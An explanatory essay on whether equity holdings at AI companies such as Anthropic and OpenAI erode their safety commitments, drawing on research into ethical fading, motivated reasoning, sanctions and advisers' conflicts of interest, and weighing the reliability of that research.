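# How personal financial stakes erode commitments to AI safety, and which safeguards work

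## Equity and commitments at AI companies

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pay their founders and staff partly in shares, and some of these companies have also promised to put safety or a public mission ahead of profit. A founder of such a company has a duty to keep the promise but may lose money if the company keeps it. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person's duty may conflict with their personal gain. The term describes the person's position, not their behavior, so a judge who owns stock in a company on trial has a conflict of interest even if the verdict is fair.

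The question of whether personal financial stakes erode safety commitments has come up most sharply at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded mostly by Elon Musk. Newsday (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had become a business worth $852 billion. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in January 2021. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. OpenAI also plans a listing but has postponed it.

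### How people come to own shares

Equity is ownership of shares in a company, which rise and fall in value with the company. Employees usually come to own their promised shares gradually, on a vesting schedule. Vesting often takes four years at American technology companies, and employees who leave sooner lose their unvested shares, so resigning in protest can be expensive. Some employees hold restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest. Others hold options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed at the start. An option pays only if the share price rises above that fixed price, so when the share price falls, an option loses a larger percentage of its value than an ordinary share does.

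A private company's shares have no exchange price, so the nearest substitute is the price investors paid in the latest funding round. Anthropic raised $45.7 billion in a round in May and June 2026, at the equivalent of $58.90 per ordinary share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calls such a price only a rough guide, because the investors received preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shareholders lack. Employees of a private company can sell their shares only when someone arranges a sale. The company often arranges one through a tender offer, in which investors buy from employees at a set price.

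In an initial public offering (IPO), a company lists on the stock market and sells new shares to the public, and existing holders may sell some of theirs. The share price is then public every trading day. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

Insiders usually cannot sell all their shares when a company goes public. They sign lock-up agreements, which bar sales for a time so that a flood of shares does not swamp the market. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes the timetable in Anthropic's prospectus. Directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. Four more batches, of 303 to 353 million shares each, become available for sale between December 15 and February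 2. About 1.7 billion follow just after the company publishes its annual results, and the rest in steps over the next year. During that period, insiders hold many shares that have a public price but cannot yet be sold, so a decision that lowers the price makes those shares worth less before their owners can sell them.

### Who owns what

American law requires a company to publish a registration statement before a listing, and the statement must disclose what its leaders own. The ownership table in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, covers holdings as of September 30. The seven co-founders have nearly equal stakes, from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has 240.6 million. Each count includes about 2.8 million options and stock units that vest within 60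 days. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder owns about 1.4% of the company and that the seven together own about a tenth. Benjamin Mann, whom people often describe as another co-founder, does not appear in the table, so the size of his stake is not public.

A holding of 240 million shares was worth $14.1 billion at the private-round price of $58.90 and $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended prospectus, each founder planned to sell about 3.38 million shares, or about 1.4% of their holding.

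Anthropic's founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic describes as "financially disinterested", elects a majority of the directors.

Employees well below the top also hold large stakes. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages nearly $44 million each, or about $17 million if the total includes the founders' shares. Individual holdings vary widely, since people who joined early received shares when the price was far lower. The engineers who test a model, and the managers who decide whether a test result is good enough, are therefore likely to own shares too.

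Less is public about OpenAI, because a private company does not have to publish a table of this kind. The best figure comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company. He was testifying in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins. At the $852 billion valuation, Brockman's stake comes to about 3.5%, larger than any one Anthropic founder's both as a percentage and in dollars.

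Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no direct equity in the company. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told *Vanity Fair* he has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. He now thinks turning down the stock was a mistake, partly because it made people trust him less. His position makes OpenAI a useful test of any explanation based on shares alone.

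### Why a safety decision can cost money

An AI company spends heavily long before a new model earns anything, hiring researchers and reserving computing power years ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company must pay those bills whether or not a particular model goes on sale. Delaying a model for more testing postpones the income from it, and canceling the model loses both that income and the money already spent on training.

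Competition makes a safety delay more expensive, because customers can move to a rival whose model is better this month, and some will not come back. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure of a year before. Mowshowitz still called the quarter's growth of about 45% disappointing and linked it to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors'. Prediction markets marked the company down by about 4% on the news. A company that delays a model for safety could knowingly put itself in a similar position.

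A safety decision can cost shareholders money before the company loses any customers. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so an announcement that lowers those expectations lowers the price the same day. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, argues in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if Anthropic's safety decisions hurt its profits, the stock price will react, and investors will then have reason to press the company.

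The loss to any one owner is simple to calculate:

personal loss = number of shares × price per share × fall in price

If Anthropic cancelled a model and its shares fell by 10% from the offer price of $83, a founder with 240 million shares would lose about $1.99 billion of a $19.92 billion stake. Anthropic's founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. If the founder had pledged 80% to charity and kept the pledge, about $0.40 billion of the loss would fall on the founder and about $1.59 billion on the charities. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million. If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, Brockman would lose nearly $3 billion and Altman almost nothing.

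The 10% is a hypothetical figure to show the scale. The calculation also treats options as full shares and leaves out the shares that the founders sold in the offering, though including those sales would reduce the loss by only about $28 million. It doesn't show how much the pledge weakens the incentive, because a founder who cares about the charities may count the charities' $1.59 billion as a loss too.

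Ordinary trading moves founders' wealth by more than this. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed the next day at $88.30. That fall of about 21%, which involved no safety decision, cut the value of a 240-million-share holding by about $5.6 billion.

In the one real case so far, the share price rose rather than fell after a company announced a delay. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend, within human values). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. A 7% rise on the same 240 million shares at $83 is a gain of about $1.4 billion. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not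 slow down unless its rivals did.

This is good evidence that investors do not always mark a company down for caution, but weaker evidence about the decisions that matter most. That morning's price may also have reflected other news, including weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company was postponing work that would not bring in income for months, while its existing models stayed on sale. Withdrawing a finished model in a bad quarter would be a harder test. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

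### Commitments, drift and honest revision

A commitment is a stated promise or principle that is meant to bind later choices. AI companies and their leaders have made several kinds.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so its directors have a legal duty to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests.

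A written safety policy is more specific. It names the tests a model must pass, or the protections the company must have in place, before the company trains or releases the model.

A personal pledge binds the person who makes it, at least in reputation. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." Altman has made a similar promise for OpenAI. He answered "Then it falls" when asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets after a listing and the shares dropped.

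AI companies' commitments differ in how easy it is to tell when they have been broken. A policy that requires a certain test before release leaves a record, and an outsider may be able to check whether the company ran the test. A mission as broad as benefiting humanity in the long term is compatible with almost any decision, including releasing a model early on the grounds that a more careful company should be in the lead.

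Many commitments should change over time, because AI has moved fast enough that a rule from three years ago may guard against the wrong danger. A change is honest revision if new facts or better arguments would have led someone with no stake to make it. It is drift if it weakens the commitment in a way that serves its holder's interest and the holder would not have accepted it without that interest. Both definitions depend on what the decision would have been if nobody making it had stood to gain.

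Suppose a company has promised three months of outside testing before each release and cuts this to three weeks. If the testers' records show that they find every serious problem in the first two weeks, a person with no shares would probably agree to the cut, and it is an honest revision. If the records don't show this, and the company makes the cut because a competitor is about to launch, it looks like drift. Real cases are usually less clear. The records may suggest that three weeks is enough without proving it, and a person who wants to launch may find them convincing when someone else would ask for another six months of data. Both the new evidence and the financial interest can then have contributed to the decision.

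Under these definitions, a commitment that gets stricter has not drifted, whatever its holder's motives, so Anthropic's November delay is not drift even though the founders' shares went up. Dropping a commitment because it has become expensive is not automatically drift either, since a person with no shares might also decide that it was doing too much harm to the company and to whatever good the company does. Drift does not require dishonesty. Someone whose standards have slipped may believe every reason they give for the change, and may give the same reasons as a colleague with nothing to gain. Asking people why they changed their minds is therefore a poor test for drift. A better test is whether people without a stake, given the same facts, came to the same view.

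## Ethical fading: how the moral side of a decision drops out of view

People can break a promise without being dishonest if they never notice that it applies. In *Ethical Fading*, the business ethics researchers Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) use that term for one way this can happen, in which the moral side of a decision drops out of view and the decision looks like a purely business or technical matter. Soon after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, when many people wanted more ethics training for executives, Tenbrunsel and Messick expected such training to do little, because most executives already know the rules but fail to see that a rule applies to the decision in front of them.

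In their account, a decision begins with a moral side and a self-interested side. Something in the person's surroundings, such as a deadline or a sales target, sets off self-deception, meaning that the person doesn't know how they arrived at their own opinions. The person then sorts the decision into a type, such as business, legal or personal, and asks only the questions that belong to that type. Someone who thinks they have a scheduling problem asks what a delay would cost, but not whom an early launch might hurt. They act in their own interest and still feel principled because they didn't notice a moral question.

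In ethical fading, a person never weighs ethics against profit, unlike the executive people usually picture, who weighs the two and chooses profit. Ethical fading also differs from motivated reasoning, in which a person asks whether a product is safe but judges the evidence with a slant. The idea raises an old puzzle, since anyone who hides something from themselves must in some sense know that there is something to hide. Tenbrunsel and Messick acknowledge the puzzle and leave open whether the process is conscious.

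### Four things that make self-deception easier

Suppose an AI company has promised to finish ten weeks of safety tests before it releases a model. After eight weeks, a competitor launches a better product. The tests so far have found nothing alarming, but the team has not yet checked how much the model helps people break into computers. The manager in charge of the release owns $10 million of the company's shares and has to decide whether to ship now. Tenbrunsel and Messick name four "enablers" of self-deception, and each could affect her.

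**Euphemism.** People rename an act so that it sounds acceptable. The paper's examples, which González Vicencio reproduces in online notes, include "aggressive" accounting for illegal accounting and "right sizing" for layoffs. The manager might call the early release a "staged rollout" and the missing tests "post-launch evaluation". Both phrases could be accurate, and Tenbrunsel and Messick do not object to shorthand itself, but it becomes a problem when it hides the moral question. A memo with the words "evaluation continues after launch" would be true, but its readers would not learn that the company had promised to finish the tests first.

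**The slippery slope.** People reproach themselves less as they repeat a lapse, and small steps can take them a long way if each step seems similar in kind to the one before. Perhaps the company published its test report a few days late for one model and skipped a minor test for the next. The manager then compares a two-week cut with the last release instead of with the promise, as she should.

**Errors in judging causes.** People tend to blame individuals rather than the system around them, to assign blame in ways that suit themselves, and to blame whatever they can most easily imagine being different. When testing runs late, a manager may see the launch date as fixed but not the testers' pace, so she blames slow testers, although the company chose both the date and the size of the testing team. People also judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts, and she has only declined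 to move the launch, not canceled any tests. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes a related experiment in which whether people believed a voice they heard was their own depended on how good they felt about themselves at the time.

People imagine another person's situation from their own position. The manager knows in detail how a delay would affect her team and her customers, but she has never met the hospital administrator whose records a criminal might steal with the model's help. Asking colleagues may not correct this, because they work in the same building and own the same shares. Everyone has this limit, including outside testers, so it can't explain on its own why errors would favor the launch. The manager's interest must also push them in that direction.

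None of the four is proof of ethical fading. A manager with good evidence that the last two weeks of tests were redundant might also say "staged rollout" and point out that the testers were slow.

### The Ford Pinto

Researchers on ethical fading most often cite the example of the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's engineers discovered the danger in crash tests before production, but the company went ahead. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011), in *Ethical Breakdowns*, suspect that few if any of the executives believed they were making an unethical choice. By their account, Ford put dollar amounts on a redesign, lawsuits and lives and found the redesign more expensive, a calculation that made a question about people's lives look like one about costs.

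The Pinto case is weaker evidence of ethical fading than it looks. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, pointed out in 1991 that Ford's famous cost-benefit memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers and covered new cars in general. Ford had prepared it for the federal safety regulator, not to choose the Pinto's fuel tank. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel also quote a Ford official from a 1977 magazine article, who said that anyone who told the executive Lee Iacocca about the flaw "would have been fired". If the official was right, some people at Ford saw the safety question clearly and kept quiet out of fear, not because of ethical fading.

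### A fine that made people cooperate less

Experiments give better evidence, because the researcher decides who faces which situation. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three experiments on how inspections and fines affect cooperation. In the task, as described in *Stumbling into bad behavior* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011), each participant played a manufacturer in an industry that emits toxic gas. To head off new laws, the manufacturers had made a voluntary and costly agreement to run equipment that limits the emissions. Some participants learned that they would pay a modest fine for breaking the agreement, and others that they would pay nothing.

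In both of the first two experiments, participants who faced the fine broke the agreement more often than those who faced none. In the second, Tenbrunsel and Messick also looked at what kind of decision participants thought they were making. Most of those who faced no inspections or fines thought they were making an ethical decision, while most of those who faced them thought they were making a business decision. Participants who thought the decision was an ethical one cooperated significantly more.

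Tenbrunsel and Messick explain this with two effects. The fine tells people what type of decision they face, which they call the signaling effect. The type then determines whether people pay attention to the size of the fine, which they call the processing effect, and the third experiment supported it. Invented figures make the logic easier to see. Suppose the equipment costs $100,000 a year to run, the fine is $50,000, and inspectors catch one offender in ten:

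expected fine = chance of getting caught × size of fine = 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000

With a weak fine, a manufacturer who treats the decision as business will break the agreement and expect to come out $95,000 ahead. If the fine rises to $2 million, the expected fine is $200,000 and the same manufacturer complies. Breaking the agreement is most profitable when there is no fine, so calculation alone would produce the least cooperation in that case. In the experiments, however, people cooperated more without a fine than with a weak one, apparently because fewer of them were calculating.

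Another possible explanation is distrust. Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006), in *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, found that sanction systems can undermine people's trust in one another and so reduce cooperation. A manufacturer who hears about fines may infer that the others would cheat without them, and may not want to be the only one paying for clean air. That manufacturer could still see the moral question clearly. The 1999 experiments show that the fine itself changed behavior, but they are weaker evidence of why, because someone who has decided to cheat also has a reason to describe the choice as business.

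Sooy (2016) complicated the result in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, in which 480 participants received either a case adapted from the 1999 pollution task or one about disclosing bad news to investors. Those who saw the choice as ethical complied more often and were more willing to go beyond the legal minimum. When the penalty fell on the manager personally, requiring an admission of fault led more participants to see the choice as ethical. When the admission was private, more participants still saw the choice as ethical, but they did not comply more, so noticing the moral side of a decision was not always enough. Every participant faced some sanction, so the study could not test whether a weak fine is worse than none.

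Sanctions can also make the moral side easier to see. Chui and Grieder (2019), in *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping*, varied the strength of the system for investigating misconduct in a game. Under stronger systems, people judged wrongdoing to be more unethical and less typical. Together, these studies suggest that the risk comes from token penalties. If an AI company took a small part of a team's bonus for each skipped safety test, teams might skip more tests because they would see the deduction as the price of skipping one.

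All of this happened within a single session. Codreanu (2026) uses "ethical fading" for a slower, cumulative process in which moral considerations lose their place in an organization's routines. The sanctions experiments support the idea that people can quickly change how they classify a decision, but did not test whether moral considerations fade over years.

### How a financial stake could set fading off

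The fine in the pollution task penalized people for breaking the agreement, whereas a founder's or employee's shares can reward them for breaking a commitment. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) suggest in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* that an incentive draws people's attention toward themselves and away from those their decision affects, which makes them less likely to see the decision as an ethical one. They cite a 2009 study in which an incentive made people's sense of themselves as moral come to mind less readily.

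Rees and colleagues also cite an experiment in which negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more than negotiators who could win $1. Other researchers have read this as calculation, since a bigger prize makes a lie more worthwhile. Rees and colleagues propose only that fading might also explain it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because a person who lies knowingly and a person who has stopped noticing the lie both misrepresent the facts. The difference matters for safeguards because someone who is calculating will respond to a higher chance of getting caught, while someone who has lost sight of the moral question needs another person to raise it.

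Time pressure may matter as well. In a 2009 study that Rees and colleagues describe, negotiators who stood to lose something were more likely to lie than those who stood to gain, but only when they were short of time. The manager who has to respond to a competitor's launch faces a loss and has little time.

### People who predict they will act well, and remember that they did

Tenbrunsel, Bazerman and two colleagues extended the theory in 2010 to cover what happens before and after a decision. Beforehand, people predict their behavior from their principles, or "should self". When they decide, the "want self" dominates and they focus on what makes sense right now. Afterward the "should self" returns, and they remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was. If this is right, people don't learn much from their own lapses. For example, a manager who misremembers a rushed launch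 as careful would have little reason to doubt her promise to be careful with the next one.

University of Notre Dame's *We're not as ethical as we think we are* illustrates the gap with a 2001 experiment by Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance. Women imagined a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. Of these women, 68% predicted they would refuse to answer, and 62% predicted they would ask him why he was asking or tell him the question was inappropriate. When other women faced the questions in what they believed was a real interview, none refused to answer. Of this second group, 52% ignored the harassment and answered, and 26% politely asked why he wanted to know.

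This is strong evidence that people are bad at predicting how they will behave under pressure, but a poor example of ethical fading. The women were the targets of the misconduct, and a job applicant who stays polite to a hostile interviewer has done nothing wrong. The experiment also provides little evidence about memory. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's *On Behavioral Ethics* gives some evidence on how people judge themselves afterward, describing a study in which people who had divided a resource unfairly in their own favor found the act less objectionable than people who watched someone else do the same.

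The gap between prediction and action affects how much weight to give company leaders' promises. When Altman said he would let OpenAI's share price fall, and when Amodei said Anthropic would not bend to business pressure, each was predicting his behavior in a situation that had not yet arrived. Both may have been sincere, but on the 2010 account, sincerity at that stage is weak evidence of what anyone will do later.

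### How far to trust this research

Fraud has damaged behavioral ethics, the field ethical fading belongs to. In 2012 Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely, Max Bazerman and two others published a paper reporting that people lie less on a form if they sign an honesty statement at the top instead of the bottom. In 2021 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that one of the paper's data sets, on mileage that drivers had reported to a car insurer, was fabricated. The reported distances were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped, unlike real driving distances. The journal retracted the paper that year. Ariely, who had supplied the insurance data, denied falsifying them.

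In 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in four papers Gino co-wrote, including a different experiment in the 2012 paper. Journals retracted the other three. A Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data.

A failed replication matters more for ethical fading than the retractions do. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a paid puzzle task than people who recalled ten books from high school. Among those with a chance to cheat, people given the moral reminder claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average. In 2018, 25 laboratories published the results of repeating the experiment with 5,786 participants under a plan fixed in advance. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the laboratories,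 people claimed 0.11 more puzzles after the moral reminder, a difference that chance could easily produce.

If people cheat because they have lost sight of the moral side of a decision, a reminder about morality should bring it back, but this one did not. A defender of the theory could answer that reciting commandments doesn't tell people that the puzzle task is a moral matter. A more specific reminder, such as "we promised to finish these tests first", might work, but the 25 laboratories did not test one.

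The retractions do not affect the main work on fading. Neither Gino nor Ariely was an author of the 1999 sanctions experiments, the 2004 paper, the 2010 account or the job-interview study. Nor was either an author of two later sets of experiments on conflicts of interest, one on auditors whose valuations favored their clients and the other, by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, on disclosure. The 2004 and 2010 papers are theoretical, so they are only as reliable as the experiments they draw on.

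An experiment by Gino and Bazerman warrants more caution. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel cite it as evidence that people overlook misconduct when it worsens gradually. Participants acted as auditors and decided whether to approve other people's estimates of the money in a jar. The experiment is not from one of the four papers above, but a finding that rests on Gino's data needs independent support. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by a different team, also studied how small transgressions lead to larger ones.

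One weakness of the sanctions experiments is that participants were playing a role, with no real factory or pollution. Sooy's study, the closest in design, also left out the comparison between a weak fine and no fine, which had made the 1999 result surprising.

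## How a financial stake changes what people believe

People engaged in motivated reasoning still consider safety, unlike those affected by ethical fading. A manager might read every test report on her model yet reach the conclusion that benefits her as a shareholder. She is not lying, because she believes what she says.

Researchers can tell a liar from a motivated reasoner by asking for a private opinion and paying for accuracy. A liar then has a reason to give the true figure, but a motivated reasoner gives the same slanted figure as before because she believes it. To show that the stake caused the belief, researchers also have to assign people to sides at random. Spamann (2024), summarizing research on lawyers, notes that their forecasts of their own cases lean toward their clients. But lawyers choose whom to work for, and some may have joined the side they already agreed with. AI founders'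 optimism about their own companies is similarly hard to interpret, because optimists are more likely to found a company.

### One lawsuit, read from two sides

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each knew that the other had the same pages. After reading the testimony, they each wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement and guessed how much the judge had awarded. The judge had awarded $30,560.

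Participants earned an extra $1 for guessing within $5,000 of the judge's award (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in cash. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied and they still paid the fees.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews an experiment in which researchers varied only when participants learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. Some learned their side before they read the testimony, and others learned it after they had read the testimony and written down both estimates. Among those who knew their side from the start, motorcyclists guessed an award $18,555 higher on average than drivers did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned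 it late, the gap was $6,936 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The smaller gap must be chance, because those participants had no side yet when they made their guesses.

The failed settlements matter because they cost both players money. A deal is possible only if

motorcyclist's expected award − driver's expected award < legal fees the two would save by settling

Suppose that going to the judge would cost each side another $5,000. A motorcyclist who expects an award of $45,000 will refuse anything under $40,000, and a driver who expects to pay $27,000 will refuse anything over $32,000, so they cannot agree. If they expect $35,000 and $28,000 instead, both would accept any settlement from $30,000 to $33,000. Many players who held out seem to have acted on what they believed the judge had awarded, though some may have been bluffing.

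Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their side before reading, but the effect was much smaller. When the researchers compared the hypotheses of a real effect and no effect, the new data shifted most of the weight to no effect. They still count the replication as a success, because the results went in the same direction and the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of the difference in settlements. The direction of the 1995 result is therefore more reliable than its size.

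In *Creating Convergence*, a follow-up study, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating. Of the pairs who made no list, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% of the pairs who made lists. The gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was $21,783 without lists and $4,676 with them. All the students had read the unfavorable evidence, but they apparently gave it little weight until they had to write it down. In the same researchers' earlier experiments, telling people about this bias had made no difference.

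### Auditors and agents

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts on behalf of outsiders. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether this arrangement affects what auditors think as well as what they sign. They gave 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm five difficult cases that the accounting rules did not clearly resolve. Half read that they worked for the company being audited, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. Auditors working for the company also tended to make valuations more favorable to it, but chance could explain that difference.

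The gap of eight percentage points appeared even though nobody paid these auditors to favor the company, which was fictional. They also had reason to be on guard against bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently worked at Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron and shut down after a criminal conviction.

The next experiment offered people money to be accurate. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent to advise each of them on the sale of a company called E-Settle. All four read the same documents. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. An agent earned an extra $3 if the estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

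The agents could not set aside their roles. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They knew their role might have affected them, but badly misjudged how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment with the same set-up, 57% of agents bet money that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

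The researchers also varied how the agents earned their money. Some agents got a flat $9, some got more if their client struck a better deal, and some could win future business from the client. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the type of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates. Even agents on the flat fee favored their client, though they gained nothing by doing so. Moore and colleagues suggest that money is such an obvious motive that people can tell themselves they argued for a price because of the pay, which leaves their real opinion unchanged. Without that excuse, they suggest, people more easily come to believe what they argued.

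The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of pay, since it had only 56 agents, about 19 for each type of pay. If the result is right, though, it complicates any account of AI companies that considers only shares. Sam Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI, but he works for the company and argues its case in public, as the agents did for their clients.

Real auditors may be no more aware of the influence than the agents were. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not know how much their conflicts of interest have compromised them.

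### Advisers on commission

Experiments with advisers provide better evidence that money matters, because they compare people who could earn a bonus with people who could not, or who heard about it at a different time. In "Bribing the Self" (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and offered a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they looked at the investments and others afterward, but all had the same information before making a recommendation.

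Advisers who heard about the commission before they looked at the investments recommended the one that paid it significantly more often than advisers who looked first. If they had only wanted the money, the order would not have mattered. Those who had already looked at the investments without a stake found it harder to persuade themselves that the paying one was better. In the motorcycle experiment, the gap between the sides was also larger when people knew their interest before they read the evidence. These results suggest that hiding the stake until someone has made a judgment could be a safeguard.

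Payments can keep affecting advice after they stop. In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, Chen and Gesche offered some advisers a bonus for recommending a lottery that only someone who enjoys risk should choose. The advisers then chose a lottery for themselves and advised a second client, this time without a bonus. They were up to six times more likely to choose the risky lottery, and to recommend it to the second client, than advisers who had never been offered a bonus.

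Chen and Gesche suggest that the advisers wanted to appear incorruptible. An adviser who recommends the risky lottery while the bonus lasts and drops it afterward effectively admits that the money was behind the first recommendation, and sticking with the lottery avoids that admission. This motive is a little different from sincere belief, although an adviser who also chooses the risky lottery for their own payoff is doing more than keeping up appearances with a client.

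In a post for the London School of Economics, the two researchers write that commissions on financial advice might go on biasing that advice after a ban. Similarly, an executive who sells her shares, or pledges them to charity, may keep the opinions she formed while she owned them. The experiment covered only one change of payment in a short session, so it can't show how long such opinions last.

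### Debaters who come to agree with themselves

Company leaders spend much of their time making a case to investors, customers, recruits and governments, and making a case can itself change what a person believes. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied this at international debating competitions, where organizers randomly assign each team a side of the motion. Debaters know the assignment is random, and most have argued against their own opinions many times.

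The researchers reported in a 2022 paper that debaters shifted toward their side on questions of fact and became more confident that it was the stronger one. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers.

Debaters may persuade themselves because conviction helps them win. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) makes it less likely that this is the full explanation. Participants with an assigned role in a court case learned that the judge had already decided, so they had no one left to persuade. When they then gave their own verdicts, they still favored their assigned side.

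*More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling civil lawsuits, describes psychologists who assessed the risk posed by criminal defendants, all working from the same facts. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defense had. An AI company's safety team is in a similar position, because its members are experts who have a professional duty to be impartial but are paid by one side.

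### People who received shares or land

An employee may own shares for a decade, much longer than the hour an agent's role lasts. Three studies examined whether acquiring an asset changes people's opinions, and two of them assigned the assets at random.

Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters small holdings of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, worth about $100 or less, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. The researchers sent no political messages. The new investors were roughly four to six percentage points more likely than voters who received no assets to vote for parties that supported the peace process. They also objected less to concessions for peace.

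No single vote could noticeably change the value of $100 in shares, so the voters were not acting for profit. Jha and Shayo conclude that owning the assets made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict. In a similar experiment in England, Yotam Margalit and Shayo later gave participants money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on questions about merit, personal responsibility and equality, and on some policy questions. Margalit and Shayo attribute the change mainly to growing familiarity with markets and less distrust of them.

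These explanations make it harder to use the two experiments as evidence of motivated reasoning. A person who follows share prices for seven weeks and learns that wars damage the economy has learned something true, so a change of mind may be honest. But ownership also affects which facts people look for. A shareholder in an AI company has a reason to read about revenue, rival models and new medical uses, and less reason to read about how a model might help someone build a weapon. She may end up with a lopsided picture even if everything she learns is accurate.

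The third study involved a much larger asset and a much longer period. In 1981 about 1,800 poor families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires, believing that it belonged to the state, but it had private owners. The government later offered to buy out the owners so that the families could have legal title. Some owners accepted and others fought the offer in court, so neighboring families ended up with different rights for reasons unrelated to the families themselves.

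In a 2007 paper, Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared families who had land titles with neighbors who did not, using a 2003 survey conducted about 14 years after the first families received titles. Families with titles scored 20% higher on an index of beliefs that favor a free market, such as the belief that a person can succeed without the support of a large group. Their opinions were close to those of the general population of Buenos Aires, although they were much poorer and otherwise lived like their neighbors without titles.

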